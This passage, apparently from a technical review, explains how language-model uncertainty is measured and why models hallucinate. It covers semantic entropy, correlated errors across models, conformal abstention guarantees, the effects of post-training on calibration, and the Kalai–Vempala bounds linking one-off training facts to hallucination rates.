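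Tan and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. On science questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while consistent errors, which repeated sampling misses, stayed about as common or increased slightly. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors in larger models.

The exact count depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. The program divides the logits by the temperature before applying softmax, so a lower temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely. Tan and colleagues used 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues used 1. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 90% and one other answer 10%. At a temperature of 1, the chance that 15 samples all repeat the wrong answer is 0.9^15, or 21%. At 0.5, the wrong answer's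 probability rises to 98.8%, and the chance that all 15 samples repeat it rises to 83%. At a temperature of 1, the samples would probably have varied for some of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted as consistent.

Repeated answers sampled at a temperature of 1 can also agree often without being reliable. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which 53 members of a graduate course sampled 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. One test was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In 77% of the GPT-4.1 results, at least 80% of the samples gave the same option, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave less consistent answers and was slightly more accurate. Prompting GPT-4.1 mini to reason first cut the error rate among its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

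Ding found a similar pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, though with only 48 questions and ten samples for each. Its answers reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error rate at that level of agreement was 20%.

Part of this agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content on only 56% of the questions. Changing the order or wording between samples should expose this false agreement, and some methods that Wang and Zhang review do reword the question. Ding also suspects that a few answer keys are wrong or ambiguous, which would make the models look worse than they are.

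In long replies, one error can make later errors look more certain. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, computed semantic entropy for false claims in replies by four Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28 to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for those that began a run, and the claims that followed another were almost four times as common. Later errors probably look more certain because they have to fit what the model has already written, just as a final answer fits the mistakes in its chain of thought.

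### Asking a different model

When one model repeats a mistake, a second model may not make it. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made consistent errors. Comparing answers across models is therefore a natural way to address such errors.

Hamidieh and colleagues built a score from this idea. They sample answers from several models and measure how similar one model's answers are to the others'. If a model always answers "15 June" while the others give different dates, its answers match each other but not theirs. On SimpleQA, using this score raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their main experiments used five open models and kept the total number of samples at ten by drawing two answers from each model instead of ten from one. Performance improved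 on average on every dataset, with the largest gain, 0.15, on questions that require combining several facts.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) computes the probability that the second model gives to the first model's answer and treats a low value as a sign that the answer may be wrong. This takes less compute than having the second model write its own answer.

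However, different models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% of the questions right, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more when they are wrong, so the problem may grow as models improve.

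*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. The lower human figures suggest that surprising outcomes don't fully explain the correlation between the models, although those figures come from different questions.

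Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much correlated errors matter. Suppose two models each judge whether claims are true. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept 0.5% of the false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both would accept 2.5%, five times as many.

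Pairing models from different families, a common precaution, did little to stop both from accepting the same false claims when Gorbett and colleagues tested it. They used 15 open models and read each model's judgements with probes, small classifiers trained on its activations. Compared with same-family pairs, mixed pairs had a lower error correlation (0.26, down from 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share also depended on the models' individual error rates, which varied widely.

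They also offer a check that needs no answer key. It pairs opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. The check can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

These results differ from the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found partly because the tests differ in how many wrong answers are possible. Two models that misjudge a true-or-false claim must give the same answer, but two that get a birthday wrong have hundreds of dates to choose from. Ding accounted for chance agreement in a small test. On the 14 questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times (71%), compared with about 38% expected by chance. Shared mistakes are therefore real, but tests with few options make them look more common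 than they would be on open questions. Agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is right, though disagreement is a useful warning.

### Samples, judges and open questions

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and grouping them adds more. Farquhar and colleagues compare each new answer with one member of every existing group, checking entailment in both directions. For ten answers, this takes 18 entailment judgements if they all agree and 90 if they all differ. Li, Fang and colleagues found that gathering such evidence often accounts for most of the computation a detector uses.

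Checking for agreement can take less computation. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once a consensus has formed. The rule used 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, and its majority answers were wrong as often as those from all 50. The checks that need the least computation compare just two answers. Some researchers train probes to predict semantic entropy from a model's activations without repeated sampling.

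The score also depends on the judge that groups the answers. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers were "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the judge put them in separate groups and the method wrongly flagged a confabulation. An even split like this adds 0.69 nats, more than twice the entropy in the example where one of ten birthdays differed. A judge that is too lenient causes the opposite error by merging answers that differ in meaning. Dixon recommends fixing the groups in advance and testing them on new cases, which is possible for a short list of diagnoses but harder for open questions.

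Questions with several right answers can produce high entropy even when the grouping is perfect. If someone asks for a Shakespeare play, ten different correct titles give the maximum entropy. Comparing models doesn't solve this. Hamidieh and colleagues found their measure of disagreement between models least useful for summarising news articles, where many different summaries are acceptable, and most useful where there is one right answer that the models phrase similarly.

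### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Semantic entropy has no built-in threshold for abstaining. A value of 0.33 nats might correspond to an error rate of 5% on one set of questions and 40% on another. Conformal abstention chooses a threshold using a sample of questions with known answers. It borrows from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that provides guarantees for scores of any quality, so it can also be used with token probabilities or stated confidence.

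The guarantee that conformal abstention provides varies between versions. According to Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, an earlier version by Yadkori and colleagues limits the probability that the system both answers and is wrong. This guarantee can be weak, because a system that answers only 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong gives wrong answers to just 5% of all questions. Users would usually care more about the error rate among the answers they receive.

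Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, limit that rate directly. The user chooses a maximum error rate α and a probability δ that the procedure may fail. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Run the model on the labelled questions and record each answer's uncertainty score and whether the answer is right.
2. Take a list of K possible thresholds, fixed before looking at the results.
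3. For each threshold, count the n answers that the system would give, find the share that are wrong, and add a safety margin of √(ln(K/δ) / 2n).
4. Choose the most permissive threshold for which this total is at most α. If there is none, report that the target is out of reach.

Suppose α is 10%, δ is 5% and there are 20 possible thresholds. If one threshold accepts 1,000 answers and 40 of them are wrong, the observed error rate is 4%. Adding the margin of 5.5 points gives 9.5%, which is below α, so the threshold passes. If it accepts only 200 answers and 8 are wrong, the observed rate is still 4%, but the margin grows to 12.2 points, and the threshold fails because the total is 16.2%. Dong and Shinnou also give an alternative bound that is often less strict for small samples.

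The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the labelled sample, the procedure either returns no threshold or returns one whose true error rate among answered questions is at most α. This guarantee applies to the average over all answered questions, not to any particular answer or type of question. It also requires the correction for trying K thresholds. The paper's pseudocode omits this correction and takes its thresholds from the labelled sample itself, so the theorem doesn't cover the pseudocode as printed.

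A threshold cannot make a poor score informative. If a model's answers are wrong 20% of the time even when all its samples agree, no threshold on semantic entropy can bring the error rate down to 10%, so a sound procedure for choosing one will usually return none.

Xu and colleagues take a different route, in which the user chooses how often the system should answer. They then bound the accuracy of its answers using Bayes' rule:

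P(right | answers) = P(answers | right) × P(right) / P(answers).

If a model is right on 60% of questions and the system answers half of them, a useless score would keep half of the right answers, leaving accuracy at 60%. A score that kept 70% of the right answers would raise accuracy to 84%. One step in the proof is not rigorous because it treats the model's accuracy on the labelled sample as its true accuracy. With 100 questions and 50 right answers, the true accuracy could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

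Both guarantees assume that new questions come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Suppose that, at the chosen threshold, the model gets 2% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones wrong. If 90% of the answered questions in the labelled sample are easy, the error rate is 4.8%. If users later ask harder questions, so that half of the answered ones are hard, the rate rises to 16%, although the model and the threshold are the same. The labelled sample contains no information about this change, so the calculation can't allow for it. An update to the model can also break the guarantees, and in either case the developer needs a new labelled sample.

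## How pretraining calibrates a model and what later training does to it

Conformal abstention needs labelled questions because a raw uncertainty score may be far from the model's real accuracy. Base models have one score that needs little correction, called semantic confidence, which is the share of a model's repeated answers to a question that have the most common meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that this share is usually close to the chance that the most common answer is right, although the models weren't trained for this. They also explain why learning to predict the next token should produce this calibration, and when it should fail.

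### Why miscalibration raises the training loss

Pretraining minimises log loss, which is −ln of the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed. Suppose a base model is overconfident on some group of questions. Its semantic confidence is 70%, but its most common answer is right only 60% of the time. Now multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by 6/7, and the probability of everything else by 4/3. Confidence drops to 60%, and the probabilities still add up to one. The part of the average loss that depends on this split changes from

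−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696

to

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.673.

The rest of the loss, which depends on the choice of wording and on how the other answers share their probability, stays the same. The model's loss has fallen by 0.023 nats per question without the model learning any new facts. An underconfident model could get a similar reduction by shifting probability the other way.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general version, that a model is perfectly calibrated in semantic confidence if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. The adjustment may depend on the model's confidence but must treat all wordings of the top answer alike. The theorem holds for any rule that sorts answers into groups, and a second version covers nearly calibrated models.

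### Predicting an answer before writing it

A language model writes one token at a time, so it can't directly adjust the probability of a whole answer. When asked for the capital of France, it might begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The". If "Paris" always leads to the top answer, the model should multiply that token's probability by 6/7. If a first token never leads to the top answer, the model should multiply its probability by 4/3. If "The" leads to the top answer 70% of the time, its probability should stay the same, since 0.7 × 6/7 + 0.3 × 4/3 = 1.

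So the network has to compute how likely it is to end up with the top answer before it writes any of it. This depends only on how its own answers would be distributed, not on which answer is correct. In another theorem, Nakkiran and colleagues show that if these probabilities are available at every point in the reply, a small circuit added to the model could compute the adjusted token probabilities.

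The rest of the explanation is conjecture, because the theorems don't show that training finds these reductions in loss. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy to learn, which earlier proofs about idealised training partly support. They also assume that a model trained on a huge and varied collection of text behaves as if it had trained on the test questions. The proofs therefore link calibration to loss, but don't guarantee that any actual model is calibrated.

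The first assumption fits how developers train language models. They closely watch the log loss on new text and stop training before it rises. Image classifiers are often overconfident, and Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to developers who keep training for accuracy after the log loss on new images has started to rise.

### Testing the explanation

The explanation predicts that a base model will be well calibrated when it answers directly but poorly calibrated when it reasons first on hard maths problems, because it usually can't predict the result of a long calculation in advance. The explanation gives no reason to expect calibration in models trained with reinforcement learning or on human preferences, but doesn't rule it out.

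Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct-2 (a harder maths set), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt included five example answers, written as a short phrase, a full sentence or, for maths, a chain of thought. The researchers sampled 50 replies per question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning.

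Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Larger models were not better calibrated, unlike in earlier studies of base models on multiple-choice questions. A small model stays calibrated as long as its answers to a question vary when it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly.

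Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Base models were calibrated on maths problems when they had to answer at once, but chain of thought made them underconfident on the same problems. If 30 of 50 chains reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones, semantic confidence is only 60%, yet the most common answer is correct. When this happens on almost every problem, the model's accuracy is far higher than its confidence. Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder set.

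To test the condition directly, the researchers added a small set of trainable weights to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained those weights to predict the spread of the model's final answers to GSM8K problems from the question alone. The original model was well calibrated where this worked well and poorly calibrated where it worked badly. However, most of the bad cases involved chain-of-thought answers, so the correlation largely repeats the earlier comparison between answer styles. The one independent case is the smallest model answering in sentences, which predicted its own answers poorly and was also poorly calibrated.

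### Why the loss matters

Three versions of Mistral 7B help to separate the effects of different kinds of post-training. The first is the base model, and the second had supervised fine-tuning on example replies. The third had the same fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of replies and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The third version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

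Supervised fine-tuning uses the same log loss as pretraining. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets the best expected score by giving each answer its true probability. If, as far as the model can tell, three answers to a question have chances of 60%, 30% and 10% of being right, it does best by giving them those probabilities.

Suppose training instead gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that gives three answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, each with a matching chance of being right, earns 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46 points on average. If it always gave the first answer, it would earn 0.60. Training therefore pushes the model towards giving the first answer every time, with a semantic confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 60%. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which stops the shift before it is complete.

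The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) gave an early sign of this effect. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the calibration error of the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the answer letters rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. The higher figure is still small compared with many of the errors measured in other models since. The same post-training made GPT-4 much better at avoiding common misconceptions, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement.

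Supervised fine-tuning can harm calibration, however. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the calibration of the open model Olmo 2 7B through its post-training, using the average token probability of its trivia answers as confidence. The calibration error was 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.196 after preference tuning and 0.212 after reinforcement learning. When they instead used the base model's token probabilities for the final version's answers, the error was 0.027, so most of the damage had probably happened by the end of the supervised stage. One likely reason is that log loss encourages calibration on the training data, and examples of good assistant replies are very different from trivia questions. The average token probability also depends on wording, which supervised fine-tuning changes a great deal.

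### Three ways to train a reasoner

Post-training can also change where in a reply the useful signal appears. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on the same set of maths problems. The supervised version learned from correct solutions by a larger "teacher" model, and the reinforcement version was rewarded for correct final answers. The third version learned through on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities at each step.

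They measured confidence by how strongly probability was concentrated on a few candidate tokens. Before the model reasoned, they tested whether this score predicted which problems it would solve by majority vote. After it reasoned, they tested whether a vote among the 10% most confident solutions beat a vote among all solutions. The table shows averages over four sets of maths problems.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
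|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The distilled version gave the best signal before reasoning, and the reinforcement learning version gave the best one afterwards. The reinforcement learning version began with almost the same confidence in right and wrong solutions, and the two separated once it had settled on an approach. The distilled version became more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones later in the reasoning. Averaging confidence over the whole solution mixes these stages. Using only the last 40% of each solution raised the reinforcement learning version's best average to 63.5%. Using only the first 60% helped the distilled version a little, but a vote among all its solutions was still better.

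Li, Du and colleagues also stopped solutions early when recent confidence fell below a threshold. They conclude that supervised training gives the best signal for this, but the evidence is mixed. With 30% of the usual tokens, the supervised version's accuracy rose by about 8 points on each of two years of the AIME, an American maths competition, compared with 5 to 6 points for the distilled version. On the larger MATH500 set, the distilled version gained 6.6 points and the supervised version 4.6.

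The experiment covers only maths and one model family. It measures how well confidence ranks solutions or problems, not whether confidence levels match accuracy. All three versions started from a model that had already been post-trained, so the results don't show how much of a base model's calibration each method would destroy.

### Borrowing the base model's confidence

If the base model is better calibrated, a developer could let the tuned model answer and use the base model to score the answer. Tan, Yang and colleagues tried this by averaging the probabilities that the base model assigned to the tokens of the tuned model's answer. They also developed a method that needs less computation because it doesn't run the whole base model. It uses a linear map to make the tuned model's final-layer activations resemble the base model's, then computes probabilities from them with the base model's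 output layer. Training the map requires questions and both models, but no correct answers.

The table shows the calibration error for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Question set | Tuned model's own probabilities | Base model's probabilities | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Natural Questions | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| WebQuestions | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| SQuAD | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
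| MMLU | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Across three model families and these five sets, using the base model cut the average error from 0.37 to 0.16. Little error remained on trivia and MMLU, but Llama's confidence was still off by 19 to 30 percentage points on the other three sets. This is compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' result, which concerns semantic confidence. The score here is instead the average token probability that the base model assigns to an answer another model chose.

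For multiple-choice questions, a tuned model's confidence can be calibrated using a base model other than its own. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that uses questions on which the two models choose the same option to find the temperature that best matches the tuned model's probabilities to the base model's. With Google's Gemma 3 12B as the base model, the method reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%. Gemma contains no record of what GPT-4o knows, so it must have supplied a more realistic general level of confidence, while GPT-4o's own scores must already have contained the information about which answers were more likely to be correct.

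Reasoning models are a much harder case. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) had base models score the answers of five Qwen3 reasoning models, with and without the reasoning text. Averaged over five sets of maths and factual questions, the AUROC was between 0.34 and 0.51 for every model, no better than chance and often worse. Zollo and colleagues suggest that long chains of thought are too unlike anything the base model would write. That can't be the whole explanation, because leaving out the reasoning didn't help, even on trivia. But their prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so an answer without any may also have been an odd continuation for the base model.

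### Is the signal only masked?

Tan, Yang and colleagues conclude from the success of their linear map that post-training doesn't entirely destroy calibration information. Their results support a modest version of this claim. A linear map can only recombine information already in the tuned model's activations, so those activations must still contain much of what determines the base model's probabilities. But the map's training target came from the base model, and a tuned model doesn't perform this conversion by itself.

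Ordinary temperature scaling, with a single temperature learned from labelled answers, gave the tuned Llama's own probabilities a calibration error of 0.02 on TriviaQA and a Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, of 0.170. The base model's probabilities scored 0.03 and 0.172. Since the Brier score also reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the tuned model seems to have kept about as much useful information as the base model had. Tuning had mainly distorted the scale of the probabilities. A temperature learned on one question set transferred badly to others, while the linear map transferred with almost no loss.

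Agreement among repeated answers also remains a good signal of correctness after post-training. For the same five Qwen3 reasoning models, it had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.85, based on 100 samples per question. Zollo and colleagues used agreement to recalibrate token probabilities without labels or a base model. They asked each of 400 questions twice and recorded whether the two answers matched. One match is weak evidence, but the share of matches among questions with similar token probabilities estimates how often the model would repeat its answer. Using that share as confidence cut the average calibration error from 0.197 to 0.069 over 36 pairings of models and question sets. The AUROC hardly changed, going from 0.655 to 0.647, so the method corrected the confidence levels without improving how they ranked the answers. It also can't correct errors that the model repeats every time.

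Part of the overconfidence may come from the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an experiment in which instruction-tuned models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when the user supplied it.

In Li, Du and colleagues' reinforcement version, confidence before reasoning still held information about which problems the model would fail, even though its AUROC fell from 0.59 to 0.32. An AUROC of 0.32 means that the model tended to be more confident on the problems it would fail, so reversing the scores would give 0.68, better than any of the other versions. A user would need problems with known answers to discover that the scores should be reversed.

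Masking can't be the full explanation, however. The right-or-wrong reward pushes the model to give its best answer every time, whether that answer has a 60% or a 90% chance of being right. If training fully achieved this, the output probabilities for a 60% question and a 90% question would be identical, and no rescaling could separate them. Any remaining difference would have to be in the activations. Real models stop short of this, so how much a simple correction can recover depends on how hard and how long the developer trained for reward.

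### What an average leaves out

Even perfect calibration describes a set of answers, not any one of them, as in the earlier example of an imaginary model that states 60% on everything. It can also hide opposite errors. If a model is 70% confident in all its answers about people, but is right 90% of the time about famous people and 50% about obscure ones, the errors cancel out when the two kinds of question are equally common.

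Pretraining should remove this gap too if the model can tell the two groups apart, because it could lower its loss by raising its confidence on one and lowering it on the other. Nakkiran and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why a base model can be calibrated on several question sets at once. The reasoning doesn't apply to differences that the model can't detect, or to questions unlike its training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

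Semantic confidence also applies to the most common of many answers, whereas a user normally gets only one. For the question whose three possible answers have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of being right, a base model that gives each with exactly that probability has a semantic confidence of 60%. Its most common answer is right 60% of the time on questions like this, but a single sampled reply is right only 46% of the time, because the model often gives one of the other two.

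## Why a calibrated model still guesses

Suppose a base model has learned nothing about a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over the 365 days of the year. Each date has a probability of 1/365, which is also its chance of being right, so the model is perfectly calibrated. When asked for the birthday, the model still gives a single date, which is almost certainly wrong.

Kalai and colleagues give two reasons for this behaviour. Pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text, and a model that does this well must sometimes write falsehoods. Developers then compare models on tests where "I don't know" never scores better than a guess.

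### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues first link two tasks, writing true statements and judging whether a given statement is true. They prove that a calibrated model that judges poorly must also write falsehoods.

They start with a finite set of plausible statements. Some are valid, the rest are errors, and the training text contains only valid ones. In the judging task, half the statements come from the same source as the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can do this task if we say that it accepts a statement when it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is

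error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is how often the model writes an error, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in real text.

The proof handles the two kinds of misjudgement separately. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's weight in the judging task. If the model rejects valid statements, some real text falls below the 1/|E| threshold. A calibrated model must place as much total probability below the threshold as real text does, but the valid statements there can hold a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must be on errors.

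For the unknown birthday, there are one valid date and 364 errors, so the threshold is 1/364. The model assigns every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so it rejects them all. It is right about every error and wrong about the valid date, which makes its misjudgement rate one half. The theorem then puts its error rate at no less than 1 − 1/364, or about 99.73%. The actual rate, 364/365, also rounds to 99.73%.

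Spelling is different, because a model can easily learn to tell "Greetings" from "Greatings". Its misjudgement rate is low, so the theorem implies hardly any unavoidable spelling errors.

A model can also make errors because its design doesn't suit the task. Trigram models, an older type, predict each word from only the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model can't distinguish when "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, and it gets at least half of these sentences wrong. Current models have a milder version of this problem when they count letters, because they process text as tokens. *Why language models hallucinate*, the 2025 preprint, reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 each time.

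### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are arbitrary facts, the term *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses for facts a model can't work out from anything else it has learned. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), which applies Kalai and Vempala's theory to scientific discovery, contrasts these with systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, whose truth follows from rules.

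For arbitrary facts, Kalai and Vempala showed that a calibrated model hallucinates at about the rate at which facts appear exactly once in its training data. The share of these one-off facts is a good estimate of how much the model has not seen. If one item is removed at random from the training data, its fact is missing from the rest exactly when it appeared only once, so the share of one-offs estimates the chance that the next item would be new. This is the Good–Turing estimate. The model may remember every one-off perfectly and still have to guess about the facts that never appeared.

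Kalai and colleagues extended the result to include prompts and abstention. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training items, s is the share that are one-offs, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The supplement by Kalai and colleagues derives the third term as 6 ln(300N)/√N and rounds it up slightly.

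Suppose a model trains on 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday.

| Term | What it allows for | Value |
|---|---|---|
| s | One-off birthdays | 20% |
| 2/m = 2/364 | Two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know" | −0.55 points |
| (35 + 110.5)/10,000 | Luck in which items the training data contains | −1.46 points |
| δ | Miscalibration | 0 for a calibrated model |
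| Bound | | 18.0% |

A calibrated model therefore gets at least 18.0% of birthdays wrong, but it need not do much worse. A model that memorises every birthday in the data and guesses evenly among the possible dates for the others is calibrated, and its error rate is at most 20.1%.

With only 10,000 items, the third term grows to 90 points and the bound falls to −71%. An error rate can't be negative, so a bound below zero doesn't constrain it. If 20% of the items are one-offs, the bound stays below zero until there are about 330,000 items. The bound is this low because the proof needs a large safety margin. Small datasets are no safer, since the model would still have to guess the missing birthdays.

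The theorem also has limits that more data won't remove. It assumes that users ask about each person as often as the training text mentions that person, and that nothing in a question gives a clue to the answer. The second term depends on the question with the fewest wrong answers, so adding one true-or-false question to the set raises that term to 2, which makes the bound useless. The theorem works for a uniform group of facts, such as birthdays, but not for all of a model's knowledge taken together.

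More training data may not reduce the share of one-offs either. Kalai and Vempala note that, in many collections where a few items are common and most are rare, a constant share appears exactly once however large the collection grows. Models are also notorious for inventing references to books and articles, which the theory doesn't explain, because titles usually appear in many places, such as catalogues and authors' websites. The cause may be that neural networks store titles unreliably, as mentioned earlier, in which case the share of one-offs doesn't account for these hallucinations.

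### Testing the relation on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on models whose training data they could control completely. They first used bigram models, which pick each item from the previous one alone, and trained them on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements the models wrote rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to 50%. Miscalibration rose as well, which is how the hallucination rate could stay so far below the share of one-offs. (The earlier theorem has no prompts and needs a much smaller safety margin, of 7 points for 10,000 items.)

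They then fine-tuned four small transformers, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, data with fewer one-offs led to fewer hallucinations. They also tried to make the models less calibrated by repeating some of the biographies. In the smaller T5 model, repeating 5% of them ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40%. The model's accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving without the repetition.

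The experiments only weakly support using repetition as a remedy. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current assistants, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it. Miao and Kearns also measured hallucination by letting the models write biographies freely, so a model could lower its score by writing about the people it had seen most often. That wouldn't help a user who asks about someone else. The experiments do support the main prediction, that more one-off facts lead to more hallucination, but only in small models and artificial data.

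### Two meanings of calibration

"Calibrated language models must hallucinate" uses "calibrated" to describe the text a model writes, not the confidence it reports. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the pieces of information it writes with a given probability occur, on average, at that rate in natural text. Calibration of reported confidence depends instead on how often the answers are right, so the title doesn't mean that honest confidence causes falsehoods.

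Three hypothetical models have learned the same 80% of birthdays, and the other 20% were not in their training data. The models differ only in how they respond to questions about those missing birthdays.

| Reply about an unseen birthday | Matches the training text? | Confidence matches accuracy? | False answers, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random date, with 0.3% confidence | Yes | Yes | 20% |
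| Always 1 January, with 100% confidence | No | No | 20% |
| "I don't know", with 0.3% confidence in any date | No | Yes | 0% |

The bound doesn't require the last model to hallucinate, because its δ of 20 points cancels out the 20% of one-offs. Its output rarely matches real text, in which people state birthdays rather than decline to give them, but its confidence is accurate. So a model can express its uncertainty accurately without hallucinating, provided that its output can differ from its training text.

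Pretraining doesn't let the model withhold an answer. If it gives every possible date for a person's birthday a probability of zero, its log loss becomes infinite as soon as the training text states that birthday. Kalai and colleagues show that adding "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't fix this. The model would learn how often people write "I don't know" about a question, but post-training would still have to teach it to abstain based on what it has learned itself.

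Kalai and colleagues conclude that a well-behaved assistant "should be poorly calibrated", but this is true only of the text it generates. Kalai and Vempala illustrate the trade-off between calibration and hallucination with GPT-4's loss of calibration in post-training, though they note that the figures come from a multiple-choice test. Those figures measure the model's confidence in its answers, so they aren't evidence that reducing hallucination requires making that confidence less calibrated.

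Abstaining at the right times may take less ability than answering correctly. OpenAI's web page *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a small model with no ability in Māori, which can decline any question in that language, while a model with some ability has the harder task of estimating how confident it should be.

### Claims that hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala write that their theorem does not mean hallucination is inevitable, and OpenAI's page lists inevitability as a misconception. Other researchers have proved stronger results, whose assumptions are worth examining.

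Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They keep two assumptions from the earlier theorem, that true statements are rare and that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, the hallucination rate depends on how often the model writes statements missing from its training data, which they call innovation. Suppose 1 in 365 of the missing statements is true, and 5% of a model's statements are missing from its training data. On average, 4.99% of its statements will be false, whether or not it is calibrated and however much data it trained on.

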